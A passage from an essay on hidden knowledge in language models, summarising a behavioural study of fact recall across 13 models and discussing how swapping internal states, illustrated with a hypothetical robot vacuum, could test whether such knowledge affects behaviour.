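Whether knowledge counts as hidden also depends on how hard we have tried to bring it out. The definition compares the probe with every possible external method, but the study could test only three. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia using only the models' behaviour. It counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. A fact counts as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played.

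The strongest models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. Letting them reason before answering reduced the failures to 11 or 12 per cent. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only from inside a model. They didn't test this on the answers that never appeared in Gekhman's 1,000 attempts. If it holds for those answers too, inspecting the internals and choosing a suitable task would often find the same knowledge.

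Finding a fact in a hidden state doesn't show that it can affect what the system does. To test that, we would have to alter the state. We could replace the vacuum's suspected model of its owners with one from a vacuum in another household, leave the rest of the machine alone, and see whether its behaviour changed. This would apply the kidnapping test to one part of an agent. But the swap would make no difference while the vacuum is only cleaning, so we would also have to give it a task that needed the model.

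We would also have to know what to look for. Gekhman and colleagues could train and test their probe because they had thousands of questions with known answers. An owner who doesn't know that their vacuum has been learning about human psychology wouldn't think to write questions on that subject.
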